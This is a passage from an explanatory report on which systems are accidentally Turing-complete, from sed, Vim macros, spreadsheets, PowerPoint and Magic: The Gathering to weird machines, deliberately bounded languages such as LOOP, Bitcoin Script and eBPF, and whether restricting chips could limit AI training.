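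A Sieve script has no loops or functions, so it runs from top to bottom at most once per message. A server's operator can count the tests in a script and know that no message will trigger more than that, which is one attraction of deliberately weak languages. Sieve's tests also return only true or false and can't change anything, so one test can't store information for a later one to read.

The standard that replaced Showalter's in 2008 makes a narrower claim. Guenther and Showalter (2008), in *Sieve*, wrote that the "base language was not designed to be Turing-complete". This describes only what the designers intended for the base language, whereas the old sentence was a statement of fact about the whole language. The reason given still mentions loops and functions, but no longer variables.

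Scripts can extend the base Sieve language by naming extensions in a `require` command. Some later extensions add variables, a command for including another script, and a loop over the parts of a message, such as its text and attachments. Variables provide memory but not repetition. The loop provides repetition, but it ends after going through the message's finite number of parts. A script that could include itself, directly or through another script, could repeat without limit.

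A server that refuses such circles therefore keeps the guarantee that every script finishes, even with all three extensions. A server that allowed them would lose the guarantee, though that alone would not prove that Sieve could run any program. An operator who wants a weak language has to check which extensions the server supports.

### sed and its three-line loop

The Unix program sed edits text by following a script, usually one line of text at a time. Its main command is find-and-replace, and it can also jump from one place in the script to another. This script does van Heusden's subtraction by the shorter method:

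```
:a
s/101/0/
ta
```

The first line marks a place in the script and names it `a`. The second replaces the first `101` in the text with `0`, which removes a 1 from each side of the separator. The third jumps back to `a` if the second line made a replacement; otherwise, the script ends.

Given `1101`, sed makes one replacement, which leaves `10`. It jumps back, finds no `101`, and stops with the answer 1. Given `111110111`, which is 5 − 3, it makes three replacements and stops at `110`.

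A bigger program only needs more lines in the middle. The adding machine from the start of this report takes seven replacements, and putting them between the first and last lines above gives a working adder in sed. Any Turing machine's table can be turned into a list of replacements in the same way, so sed is Turing-complete. In CrankyBear's online discussion *A proof that Unix utility sed is Turing complete*, one participant recalled an algorithms course at Moscow State University where students learned to describe a computation as a tape with a table or as a string with a list of replacements, and proved that the two are equally powerful. He found the replacements much more fun to program.

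### A Vim macro that calls itself

sed's designers included a jump command, so the loop is hardly hidden. In the text editor Vim, a loop can come from a feature that seems to do nothing but save typing. Vim can record a series of keystrokes, called a macro, and play it back. Someone who has to make the same correction on fifty lines can make it once while recording and then replay it.

Vim can also record the keystrokes that play a macro. The following example starts with the cursor on a line containing `111110111`.

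| Keys | What they do |
|---|---|
| `qaq` | Start recording in a slot named a and stop at once, which leaves the slot empty |
| `qa` | Start recording in slot a again |
| `:s/101/0/` and Enter | Replace the first `101` on the line with `0` |
| `@a` | Play slot a, which is still empty, so nothing happens yet |
| `q` | Stop recording |
| `@a` | Play the finished macro |

Slot a now holds an instruction to make the replacement and another to play slot a again. The user made the first replacement while recording, so the line already reads `1111011`. The last `@a` makes the second replacement and then plays the macro again, which makes the third and leaves `110`. The macro plays once more, but there is no `101` left to replace.

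Vim abandons a macro as soon as one of its commands fails, so a failed search prevents the next `@a` from running and ends the loop. This lets the macro choose whether to continue. The text on the line is the memory, and it can grow until the computer runs out of space.

A Vim macro normally stops at the first command that fails, but most of a Turing machine's rules fail to match at any given moment. Adding the letter `e` to the end of a replacement command makes Vim continue when it finds no match. A macro can therefore try every rule in the table with that option, then search without it for any state letter except the one that means "halt", and then play itself again. When the machine halts, the search fails and the macro stops.

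The macro doesn't use Vim's scripting language, so disabling scripting would leave this loop intact. To prevent the loop, an administrator would have to remove either keystroke recording or the ability to play one recording from inside another. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* leaves text editors out of its main list because its author considers such encodings all much the same.

### Chess without a loop

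Carlini's chess engine, the list of 84,688 find-and-replace commands mentioned earlier, does a lot without repetition. Its commands use regular expressions, a notation for patterns such as "any run of characters up to the end of the line". Before writing the game logic, Carlini built a small set of instructions out of these commands, then wrote a program that translates ordinary-looking code into those instructions.

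The text that holds the program's stack and variables begins with the marker `%%`. To put a value on the stack, a command finds the marker and the heading below it, then inserts a line under that heading. To read a variable, a command finds the line with the variable's name and copies the value to the top of the stack.

The program also makes choices by altering this marker. If a condition is false, a command changes `%%` to a single `%` and a label. A later command uses the label to identify which marker to restore.

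The text can also hold several complete states, each with its own marker. A replacement acts on every match, so one command updates all of them. To find the moves for three pawns, the program makes three copies of the state, puts a different pawn in each, and runs the pawn instructions once.

The program checks the human player's move in a similar way. It creates a copy for every position the player could legally have reached and deletes those that differ from the position on the board. If none remain, it outputs "Illegal Move". Otherwise it generates its own possible replies and tests whether each would let the opponent capture its king, which would make the reply illegal. This test already requires a list of the opponent's next moves, so the program also scores the resulting positions and chooses the reply for which the opponent's best answer is least harmful.

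The program doesn't check whether the opponent replies it considers are legal, so it sometimes guards against a move the opponent couldn't make. But its own moves are always legal, and it handles castling and en passant, a special pawn capture that depends on the previous move. Carlini tested it over several thousand games. The first version took about half an hour per move, and the final one takes between one and ten seconds on his machine.

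The list chooses one move and stops. Something outside it has to apply the list again after each of the human's moves to play a whole game. The C preprocessor, which makes textual substitutions in a C program before the computer translates it, has a similar limit. According to the catalogue *accidentally turing complete*, it is Turing-complete only if someone runs it in a loop and feeds its output back in as input.

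## Borderline cases and computers nobody designed

If someone has to keep feeding the C preprocessor its own output, it's debatable how much of the computing the preprocessor does. Many of the odder claims of Turing completeness raise similar doubts, and three tests help to settle them:

- Growth: can the computation run longer and use more memory without anyone rewriting the program?
- Driver: if something outside the system keeps it going, does that outsider do any of the thinking?
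- Encoding: is it simple to put a problem into the system's terms and to read the answer? If not, the encoding may be doing the computing, as with the answer written on a brick.

### A row for every step

The computer scientist Felienne Hermans built a Turing machine in Excel before `LAMBDA` existed, using only formulas. One sheet holds the table of rules. Each row of a second sheet shows the whole tape, the machine's state and the position of the scanned square at one step. Formulas in the next row look up the matching rule and apply it. Calculating 3 to the power of 3 takes 1,832 steps, so the sheet needs about that many rows of formulas.

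In *Spreadsheets for Developers*, a notice for a talk to programmers, Hermans wrote that she had shown spreadsheets to be Turing-complete. Her machine does well on encoding, because the user types in the rules and the tape much as Turing would have written them. The user also makes no decisions once the machine is running. But it fails on growth, as Microsoft Research objected, because the formulas are the program and a longer calculation needs more formulas. Others are more lenient. In *TinyExcel*, a set of university slides, Petricek calls Excel Turing-complete because of "drag-down", copying a formula by dragging the corner of a cell.

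A commenter in *Spreadsheets for Developers* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion with the same title as Hermans's talk, explained that if copying by hand is allowed, the term "Turing-complete" no longer separates strong systems from weak ones. A device with a small, fixed memory that reads a text once from left to right and writes out an altered copy is one of the weakest in the theory of computation, but it can perform one step of any Turing machine. If a person could chain together as many of these devices as a job needed, and the result still counted as the devices' own computation, they would be Turing-complete too. According to the commenter, Excel would need a mechanism that keeps making rows until one contains the halting state. `LAMBDA` now does the equivalent.

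The spreadsheet format itself doesn't prevent Turing completeness. *An Animated Turing Machine Simulator in Forms/3*, written before `LAMBDA` was introduced, says that commercial spreadsheet languages aren't Turing-complete, but presents the research language Forms/3 as a spreadsheet language that is.

### Computers that need clicking

In PowerPoint, clicking on a shape can start an animation that shows, hides or moves other shapes, which changes what the next click will do. Tom Wildenhain had made games this way at school. When he learned about Turing machines at Carnegie Mellon University, he suspected that PowerPoint could be one, he told Digital Trends in *How Super Mario, Magic: The Gathering, and PowerPoint are low-key supercomputers*. He presented his PowerPoint Turing machine at SIGBOVIK (2017), a spoof conference that welcomes "serious realizations of joke ideas". The machine uses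 1,600 animations and 700 shapes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024), and reads its programs from punch cards drawn on the slide.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* notes that the user has to keep clicking but makes no decisions, because the user only ever clicks on the active triggers. Wonshtrum, in *PowerPointGenerator*, removed the need to move the mouse. One of Wonshtrum's slides runs Rule 110 while the user clicks repeatedly on a fixed spot, and an auto-clicker, a program that only clicks, can replace the user.

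An auto-clicker only repeats a click, but repetition is one of the three ingredients of a general-purpose computer. PowerPoint therefore qualifies only with a clicker attached. Ordinary processors also depend on a regular signal from an electronic clock, though the clock isn't considered the part that does the computing.

Expanding memory is a bigger problem in PowerPoint, because the memory consists of shapes already on the slide and the animations can't add more. Another of Wonshtrum's slides runs programs written in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. It has about 2,500 shapes and 15,000 animations, and it limits the length of the program and the depth of its call stack. Wonshtrum regards these as only performance limits, since anyone can change the numbers in the script that generates the slide. But doing so produces a different slide, which is no better than copying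 more rows in Excel. *PPSuite* (2019), a hackathon project inspired by Wildenhain's machine, includes a PowerPoint processor whose memory is fixed at 256 bytes.

CSS, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages, is a similar case. A CSS rule can change one item's appearance depending on the state of another, such as whether a box is ticked, and rules like this can run Rule 110. Older versions needed a person to click through the page. As of February 2026, according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the Chrome browser no longer seems to need any clicks, and there is a CSS version of an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Memory is still limited, because CSS styles the items on a page and can't keep adding new ones, so the page's author has to fix the amount of memory in advance.

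### A pattern that stops at 1,024 pixels

JPEG XL is an image format that saves space by predicting each pixel from its neighbours. A file can contain its own if-then rules for making the predictions, and some files contain little else. *The JPEG XL image format has demo potential*, an online discussion, includes a 50-byte image that runs Rule 110. Each pixel depends on the three nearest pixels in the row above, so each row shows one update. The decoder fills in the rows without any action from the user.

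However, JPEG XL divides images into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide so that a computer can decode several at once. The pattern therefore gets no more than 1,023 updates. Anyone can raise Sendmail's limit of 100 attempts and recompile the program for their own use. The limit in JPEG XL is harder to change because other people's software has to be able to read the file.

The top row of the 50-byte image is also black except for one white pixel at the right-hand end. That is enough to show how Rule 110 behaves, but it doesn't encode a chosen program. Encoding one would take a starting row like Cook's, and 1,024 pixels leave little room for that.

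### Forced moves in a card game

Alex Churchill's first Turing machine in the card game Magic: The Gathering needed four players. It failed the driver test because some of its cards used the word "may", so a player could stop or alter the calculation by declining an optional action.

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, replaced these cards with ones whose effects are compulsory. Once the board is set up, neither player has any decisions left to make.

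The tape is a row of creatures. A creature's type stands for a symbol, so an Elf is one symbol and a Rhino another. Magic's rules have no concept of one card being next to another, so a creature's strength shows how far it is from the scanned square, starting at 2 for the scanned square itself. Its colour shows which side it is on. Each step of the machine goes like this:

1. Alice has to cast a spell that weakens every creature by 2. This kills only the creature on the scanned square.
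2. One of Bob's cards reacts to the death of that type of creature by creating a new one. The new creature's type is the symbol to write, and its colour gives the direction to move.
3. Further spells strengthen the creatures on one side and weaken those on the other, which corrects all the distances.

Bob has 36 of these reacting cards, one for each rule of a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. The players write the rules using other cards that change a card's wording, for example by replacing "Cleric" with "Elf".

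This machine passes the growth test. A special creature marks each end of the tape, and when the machine reaches one, the cards create a blank square and put a new marker one place further along. Alice wins if the simulated machine halts; otherwise, the game is a draw under Magic's rule about endless loops.

Churchill and colleagues also had to make sure that players couldn't bring in computing power from outside. Some cards require a player to choose a number, and by convention players accept any description they can agree on. With certain cards in play, whoever names the larger number wins, and no computer can always work out from their descriptions which of two numbers is larger. The paper therefore requires players to write numbers in ordinary binary.

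Players can make choices without carrying out the computation themselves. In a follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), a player chooses a number each turn and puts it on the tape, and the machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. The choices are input, like key presses in Tetris.

Churchill told Digital Trends that in a tabletop game he looks for unlimited turns, at least one number that can grow without limit, events that trigger other events, and a way to control which event triggers which. Games with a fixed supply of pieces have no number that can grow without limit. Card games that let players create creatures at will are better candidates, and *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds an example based on the video game League of Legends.

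| System | Can it grow without rewriting? | What drives it? | Is the encoding simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermans's spreadsheet | No, each step needs another row of formulas | Excel's ordinary recalculation | Yes |
| PowerPoint | No, the shapes are fixed in advance | Clicks that need no thought | Yes |
| CSS | No, the page's items are fixed in advance | Clicks in older versions, now the browser alone | Mechanical but long, through Rule 110 |
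| JPEG XL | Only up to 1,024 pixels | The image decoder | As for CSS, but the starting row would hardly fit |
| Magic | Yes | Players with no choices left | Mechanical but long |

### What the label is worth on a finite machine

Every real machine eventually fails the growth test, and Churchill and colleagues concede that even Magic players may run out of table space. By convention, the label "Turing complete" ignores such limits, so it doesn't indicate how large a computation a real machine can run.

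A system that isn't Turing complete can still be powerful. An Excel sheet has room for over a million steps of Hermans's machine, about 570 times as many as the machine needed to cube 3. Someone deciding whether a piece of software is safe to allow needs to know how much it can do before it reaches a limit, and who can raise that limit.

Researchers often show how serious a security flaw is by proving that an attacker could use it to perform any computation. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, considers this a poor match for what attackers want in practice. An attacker who wants to steal one password, for example, may need only a few steps.

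### Input that acts as a program

Excel, PowerPoint and Magic all operate within their normal rules in these constructions, even if their designers never had this use in mind. A weird machine, by contrast, is a computer nobody designed, formed when crafted input drives a program or chip into unplanned behaviour.

The 1990 video game Super Mario World is a harmless example. The console stores the positions of objects as numbers in memory. Digital Trends reports that Seth Hendrickson used a glitch that makes the processor read some of those numbers as instructions. Through a planned series of moves in the game, he entered a 331-byte version of another game, Flappy Bird, and ran it.

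Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term "weird machine" to a talk that described advanced hacking as finding a machine inside the target and programming it through crafted inputs. Bratus and colleagues (2011) developed the idea in *;login:*, treating an exploit, meaning an input that takes advantage of a flaw, as a program for the weird machine. A working exploit is also a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people believed it could not. As a result, according to a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, researchers stopped blaming exploits only on programmers' mistakes and began to see them as a reuse of the target's own mechanisms.

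An exact test can separate a weird machine from a language that is merely expressive. Programmers write in a source language, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) calls an attack on the translated program weird if no code in the source language could have made the program behave that way. By the same reasoning, a recursive spreadsheet formula isn't weird, because Excel's language permits it, but running Flappy Bird inside Super Mario World is, because no rule of the game lets a player install another game.

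The `mov` instruction on x86 processors is a case of mere expressiveness. As the processor's manual specifies, it copies a value from one place to another, and it does no arithmetic or comparison. Yet *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists it as Turing-complete by itself, and people have used it to run the game Doom. It can compute because programs can use data as addresses. To test whether two numbers are equal, a program writes 0 in the memory cell whose address is the first number, writes 1 in the cell whose address is the second, and reads the first cell again. The result is 1 only if the numbers are equal. In the simplest version, a single jump back to the start makes the program repeat. Blocking every other kind of calculation would therefore still leave a general-purpose computer.

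A processor can even compute without running any instructions. It uses tables to find a program's data in memory, and if they have no valid entry, it handles the resulting page fault with a fixed routine that consults more tables. Bangert and colleagues showed in 2013 that, with the right tables, handling one fault can cause another, and a chain of faults can carry out any computation. The processor is still following its published rules, though nobody designed those fault-handling rules as a programming language. An ordinary program can't set up these tables, because the operating system controls them, so the result doesn't help an outsider break into a computer.

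According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, attackers have also used a weird machine to hack dissidents. The image-compression format JBIG2 builds pictures with simple operations on bits. The attackers combined such operations into a small computer, which they used with the help of a memory bug.

### When a system is provably safe

Dullien begins with the machine that the programmer meant to build, which has a definite set of states and response to each input. The software emulates this machine on a general-purpose processor. Some of the processor's states represent states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between those states. Any other state has no meaning in the programmer's design, and Dullien calls it a weird state. A programming mistake, a hardware fault or damage to the stored program can put the processor into one.

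Once the processor is in a weird state, the program's code still responds to each new input, but it applies steps meant for valid states to an invalid one. The inputs become the instructions of a new machine, and whoever sends them is programming it. Input steers ordinary software too, but only among states the designer planned for. Nobody has mapped the weird states, so the attacker has to work out what each instruction does, and Dullien warns that they are often extremely awkward to use. He defines an exploit as a program for this new machine that breaks one of the security guarantees of the intended machine.

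Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and reveals a secret to anyone who sends the right password. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, and an attacker should have no better method than guessing. Dullien then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to flip one bit of their choice in the server's main memory, once, at any moment.

Dullien wrote the server in two ways. In the faster version, each record is stored with the address of the next one. Flipping a bit in an address can make the server start reading a record in the wrong place and mistake one part of it for another. A few more requests then reveal someone else's secret.

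The slower version keeps its records in fixed places and searches through them in order. It has no stored addresses to corrupt, so a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret. Dullien proves, again by imitation, that this barely helps the attacker. An attacker who can't flip bits could achieve the same result by sending at most 10,000 extra requests. Those requests help no more than 10,000 guesses among 4.3 billion passwords, which have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success.

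The proof covers one flipped bit in a 45-line program, and it assumes that the server is secure when nobody tampers with it. Experts often misjudge larger programs. Dullien cites flaws in Sendmail and the web server Apache that somebody exploited after many specialists had thought it impossible. But his server example shows that safety can depend on design details. Both versions do the same job on the same processor, so knowing whether the server or the processor is Turing-complete wouldn't reveal which version is safe.

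The attacker in this example never runs their own code. The server runs its approved instructions in an order that its program allows, even while it leaks the secret. A rule that blocks programs but admits data, such as an office policy that lets staff open any document but install nothing, may therefore fail to block computation. An administrator can read a spreadsheet program's manual to see what a document's formulas could do, and choose software with a weaker language if that is too much, but a weird machine has no manual. Dullien advises detecting corrupted states and shutting the program down quickly, since blocking one way of programming the machine usually leaves others.

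## Languages kept weak on purpose

Designers can keep a language from becoming Turing-complete, usually by leaving out open-ended repetition, as in SQL before 1999 and basic Sieve today. The result is a bounded language, meaning one whose programs always finish, and it can still do a surprising amount.

### Loops with a fixed length

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), described a bounded language with only five instructions. Its programs work on registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size. Three of the instructions copy a number, add one to it, or set it to zero. The other two, `LOOP X` and `END`, surround a block of instructions and repeat it as many times as the number in X. This program doubles X:

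```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the program makes five passes and leaves X at 10. X's starting value sets the number of passes, so adding to X during the loop doesn't prolong it.

The language has no instruction for subtraction, but a loop can do that too:

```
A = 0
LOOP X
  X = A
  A = A + 1
END
```

A stays one ahead of X. If X starts at 3, it becomes 0, then 1, then 2, so the program has subtracted 1. A loop can also make a choice, because if its register holds 0 or 1, its block runs either not at all or once. LOOP programs therefore have memory that can grow and choices that depend on the data. Of the three ingredients, they lack only open-ended repetition.

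A WHILE program replaces `LOOP X` with `WHILE X ≠ 0`, which checks X again before every pass. The doubling program then never stops unless X starts at 0. With an instruction for subtracting 1, the WHILE language is Turing-complete.

LOOP programs can still add, multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the thousandth prime number. Meyer and Ritchie remark that it takes a fairly careful analysis to discover a computable function that LOOP programs cannot compute.

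### What a bounded language loses

The best-known example of such a function is named after the mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann, who published the original version in 1928. The usual modern version takes two numbers and has three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) in all other cases

For example, A(2, 3) is A(1, A(2, 2)), which is A(1, 7), or 9. The calculation always finishes, because each use of a rule either lowers m or keeps m the same and lowers n, but the answers soon become enormous.

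| m | A(m, n) | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2n + 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2<sup>n+3</sup> − 3 | 13 | 29 |
| 4 | a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 | 65,533 | a number with 19,729 digits |

Each row repeats the operation in the row above, which takes one more level of nested loops. A LOOP program can compute any single row, but no LOOP program can compute every row, because each program has a fixed number of nested loops.

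LOOP programs can't compute the Ackermann function, but few people need it. A more serious limit is that no LOOP program can interpret all LOOP programs. Suppose one could, and suppose every LOOP program had a number. Someone could then write a LOOP program D that takes a number n, uses the interpreter to run program n on input n, and adds 1 to the result. Given its own number, D would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. A WHILE interpreter avoids the contradiction because it can run forever on that input.

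Bounded languages are also unsuitable for programs that should never finish, such as an operating system or a web server. Designers usually work around this by having a bounded program handle one event, such as an incoming message, while another program waits for the next event and then runs the bounded program again.

### What it gains

The restriction guarantees that every program finishes, and the program's text gives an upper limit on its running time. Meyer and Ritchie proved that this limit depends only on the number of instructions, the depth to which loops are nested, and the largest starting number. For a program of ten instructions with no loop inside another, the limit is the largest starting number doubled ten times. With one loop inside another, each step raises two to the power of the current number instead of doubling it, so 5 becomes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, which becomes 2<sup>32</sup>,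 and so on.

These limits grow so fast that they are rarely useful. Meyer and Ritchie concede that a program that needed the full limit for seven levels of nesting might as well contain an infinite loop, because for any input above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way. They also proved that no procedure can always tell when a program with three or more levels runs much faster than its nesting suggests. A procedure can easily spot a loop whose counter the program has just set to zero, but it will always miss some other cases.

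Designers who want more precise predictions have to restrict the language further. Ben-Amram and Pineles (2014) studied a weaker relative of the LOOP language and found a method that always determines whether a program's running time is polynomial. No method can do this for every program in a Turing-complete language.

A weak language can also make it possible to prove that two programs do the same job. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* notes that this matters in databases, which rewrite each query into a faster equivalent before running it.

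### Datalog, total languages and Bitcoin Script

The query language Datalog allows recursion but doesn't let a query create new values. It can find every city reachable from Edinburgh with two rules:

```
reach(Y) :- flight(edinburgh, Y).
reach(Z) :- reach(Y), flight(Y, Z).
```

The first rule adds every city with a direct flight from Edinburgh, and the second adds every city one flight beyond a city already found. Like the safe recursive SQL queries that Herlihy and colleagues defined, the program always finishes because it runs out of new cities to find. Some later versions of Datalog dropped the ban on new values. Soufflé, which programmers use to look for errors in other software, added arithmetic and became Turing-complete.

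Total functional languages restrict recursion. In Agda and Rocq, which mathematicians and programmers use to write proofs that a computer can check, a function may call itself only if its input gets smaller in some way the computer can verify. This ensures that every function finishes, because one that never returned could serve as a "proof" of a false statement. The Excel function that removes unwanted characters would be accepted, since its list of characters gets shorter with every call. The `STEPS` function would be rejected, because 3n + 1 is larger than n. To get it accepted, a programmer would have to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1, a famously hard problem called the Collatz conjecture.

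These languages are stronger than LOOP because they accept the Ackermann function, whose pair of inputs shrinks in the required sense. Agda also lets a programmer exempt a function from the check, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

Bitcoin Script sets the conditions for spending the digital currency Bitcoin, such as signatures from two of three people. Every computer that fully checks payments has to run these scripts, so a script that never finished would stall the whole network. The language therefore has no loops or recursion, and a script runs once from start to end.

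That wasn't enough to limit the resources a script could use. One early instruction joined two pieces of data. Copying a piece and joining the copy to the original doubles its length, so a script that spelled out these steps 40 times would turn one byte into about a terabyte. In 2010 Bitcoin's creator, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled this instruction and several others, including multiplication. An upgrade in 2021 relaxed other limits but didn't add loops. For example, it removed the 10,000-byte cap on script length for a new type of payment. Developers have proposed bringing back the joining instruction with a 520-byte limit on its result.

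Ethereum, a later network similar to Bitcoin, uses a language with loops and charges a fee for every instruction. A script stops when the money set aside for it runs out. Unlike Bitcoin, which restricts what a script can express, Ethereum mainly restricts how much it computes.

### The checker in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware and every other program, so a faulty program inside it can freeze the whole machine. eBPF lets administrators add small programs to a running Linux kernel, for example to inspect network traffic. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF first appeared in a kernel released in December 2014, and a checker examines every eBPF program before the kernel will run it.

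The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a two-step check. The checker first looks for loops and other forbidden structures. It then follows every possible path through the program, simulating each instruction and tracking what the registers could contain.

At first the checker rejected every program with a loop. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, called this heavy-handed and said it ruled out many useful programs. Programmers had to have each pass written out in full, as Carlini did for chess, and the whole program could have only 4,096 instructions. The kernel's developers have since relaxed the ban in stages. The table follows eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, except for the information on timers, which comes from Isovalent, a company that builds networking software on eBPF.

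| Linux version | What became possible |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | Ordinary loops, if the checker can follow them to the end |
| 5.15 | Timers that start another piece of eBPF code later |
| 5.17 | A built-in loop of up to about 8 million passes, which the checker doesn't follow one by one |
| 6.4 | Loops over a range of numbers, for which the checker examines two cases instead of every pass |

For the first change, Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: introduce bounded loops*, made the checker simulate every pass. It stops after examining a million instructions, so a loop of 1,000 instructions can make at most about 1,000 passes. eBPF Docs gives the example of a program that scans a network packet byte by byte. The packet's stated length could be as high as 65,535, so the checker starts simulating 65,535 passes and soon reaches its limit. The recommended solution is to scan only the first 100 bytes. *Did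 you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that the old limit of 4,096 instructions still applied to programmers without special privileges.

With the built-in loop, a program that is guaranteed to finish can still take impractically long. Nesting one of these loops inside another allows about 70 trillion passes, which would take nearly 20 hours at a billion per second. A third level would extend that to nearly 19,000 years.

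Sources disagree about whether eBPF is now Turing-complete. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) says it isn't, by design, because the verifier accepts only programs it can guarantee to be harmless. Isovalent says it is, and its engineers programmed Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton known to be universal, in eBPF. Each run updates the grid once and sets a timer that starts the next run two seconds later, so the game can continue forever.

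Timers allow open-ended repetition, and they pass the driver test because the kernel's clock makes no decisions. But the grid is stored in a table whose maximum size the programmer sets in advance, so the game fails the growth test, as PowerPoint does. Whether the game passes both tests doesn't affect the kernel's safety, which requires each run to hand back the processor promptly. A computation split into short runs does that even if it never ends.

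Alden (2025) writes in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* that the limits have grown because the checker has become more capable and because developers who found long, complicated programs useful asked for more room. Both pressures continue. In November 2025, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* said that the checker still rejects some safe programs, and proposed that a separate program do the difficult reasoning and give the kernel a proof to check. In May 2026, Zingerman's *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* presented a way to check all the passes of a simple loop at once. In a trial on 6,705 programs, this method more than halved the work for 89 of the 382 most complex ones, but it also rejected 38 programs that the existing checker accepted.

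Another approach is to stop a program while it is running. A newer instruction, described in *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction*, gives a loop a hidden counter, and the kernel ends the loop when the counter runs out. Stopping a program at an arbitrary point is harder because, as Alden explains, the program may be holding a lock that keeps other parts of the kernel from using shared data, and the kernel would have to release the lock safely first.

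### The Rule of Least Power

In *The Rule of Least Power*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) recommend using the least powerful language suitable for publishing information or programs on the web. In their example, if a site publishes weather figures as plain data, other people's software can put them in a table, average them or combine them with something else. If the site instead publishes a program that displays the weather, a search engine may be unable to tell that the page is about weather without running the program.

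They also argue that weaker languages are usually easier to secure, but they limit this claim to software without bugs. A weak language doesn't help if a flaw in the software that runs it creates a weird machine. Attackers have used mistakes in the eBPF checker to take control of the kernel.

"The Rule of Least Power" acknowledges that a language that is too weak leads to clumsy workarounds, and that a powerful language may be the better choice if it is already the standard. Mendelsohn later agreed with a commenter that the rule was meant for publishing on the web, not for every design decision.

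Languages don't always stay weak, even on the web. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn named CSS as an example of a language that is easy to analyse, but twenty years later it can emulate a PC's processor. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that configuration formats and other specialised languages almost always break the rule of least power.

Deliberately weak languages gain power partly because users make reasonable requests. People wanted to reuse Excel formulas, follow parts lists in SQL and scan packets in eBPF. Extensions can also add power, because each can be harmless until someone combines it with the rest. Other languages gain power by calling outside tools. Some database systems let a query call a function written in a full programming language, and some mail servers let a Sieve script start programs that the administrator has approved. People also use a stronger language to write the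 weaker one. For example, administrators of large server systems often generate configuration files from templates with loops and conditions, because the files themselves have neither.

These pressures make it hard, but not impossible, to keep a language weak. Bitcoin Script has gone without loops since 2009, partly because changing it requires agreement across a network that no single company controls.

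### Neural networks don't need unlimited loops

If a government could overcome these pressures and require every AI chip to run only a bounded language, the requirement would stop some computations, but not the training or use of AI models.

Meyer and Ritchie used a construction that shows why. It works on any program and gives each instruction a flag. An instruction acts only if its flag is on, and it then turns on the flag of the next instruction to run. The whole list sits inside a single loop of T passes. Each pass carries out at least one step of the original program until the program finishes. After that, every flag is off and any remaining passes do nothing.

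Meyer and Ritchie applied this to LOOP programs, but it also works for WHILE programs and Turing machines. A bounded language can therefore carry out any computation if someone can specify a large enough T beforehand. A LOOP program can even calculate values of the Ackermann function if the user supplies T as an extra input, though it can't compute the required T itself.

For a neural network, T is easy to name. A network consists of layers, and the main work in each layer is to multiply the incoming numbers by the weights and add up the results. SQL could already do this before it had recursion:

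```
SELECT w.unit, SUM(w.weight * x.value)
FROM w JOIN x ON w.source = x.unit
GROUP BY w.unit
```

Here `x` holds the incoming numbers and `w` holds the weights. The join pairs each number with the weights that apply to it, and the sum gives one total for each unit in the next layer. The other steps in a layer, such as replacing negative totals with zero, also take a fixed amount of arithmetic. A network with 100 layers needs 100 rounds of this, and the designer chooses the number of layers before training begins.

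A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the whole network once for each token, up to a maximum length that the operator sets. If the answer is shorter than the maximum, the remaining runs do nothing. Each token takes roughly two FLOPs per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 trillion FLOPs for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

Training adds another loop around this one. In each step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. A common rule of thumb is six FLOPs per weight for each token of training text, which gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs for the same model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Developers work out this total before they start because they have to reserve the chips. To train until the model stops improving, they can set a high maximum and stop early.

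An AI agent, which uses a model repeatedly to carry out a task, may have no preset limit and run until the task is done. But its operator can set a limit of, say, a million steps and start it again if it needs more, much as the kernel's timer restarts the Game of Life.

Existing bounded languages would be impractical for training a large model because of restrictions other than their lack of unlimited loops. Bitcoin Script has no multiplication and very little memory, and eBPF programs have to finish quickly and can't use floating-point numbers. A bounded language for AI chips would have to allow about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to permit the training run above, and would need a much lower limit to prevent it. That lower limit would restrict how much the chips compute, whatever the purpose. A ten-day weather forecast also has a fixed number of steps, and the limit would stop any forecast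 that needed as much arithmetic as the training run.

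## Can a computer be built that runs every program except one?

Lawmakers and companies usually want a computer that runs every program except the few they object to, which is more selective than a limit on operations. The best-known argument that such a computer can't be built is in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk that the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) gave at a hackers' conference in Berlin.

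### Wheels and car phones

Doctorow began with copyright. In the 1990s, media companies hoped to sell limited rights to a file, such as 24 hours with a video. A seller could encrypt the file and supply a player that unlocked it only on the agreed terms. But the seller had to stop customers from saving the unlocked file, or finding the key hidden in the player and sharing it. In practice, this meant stopping people's own computers from running certain programs.

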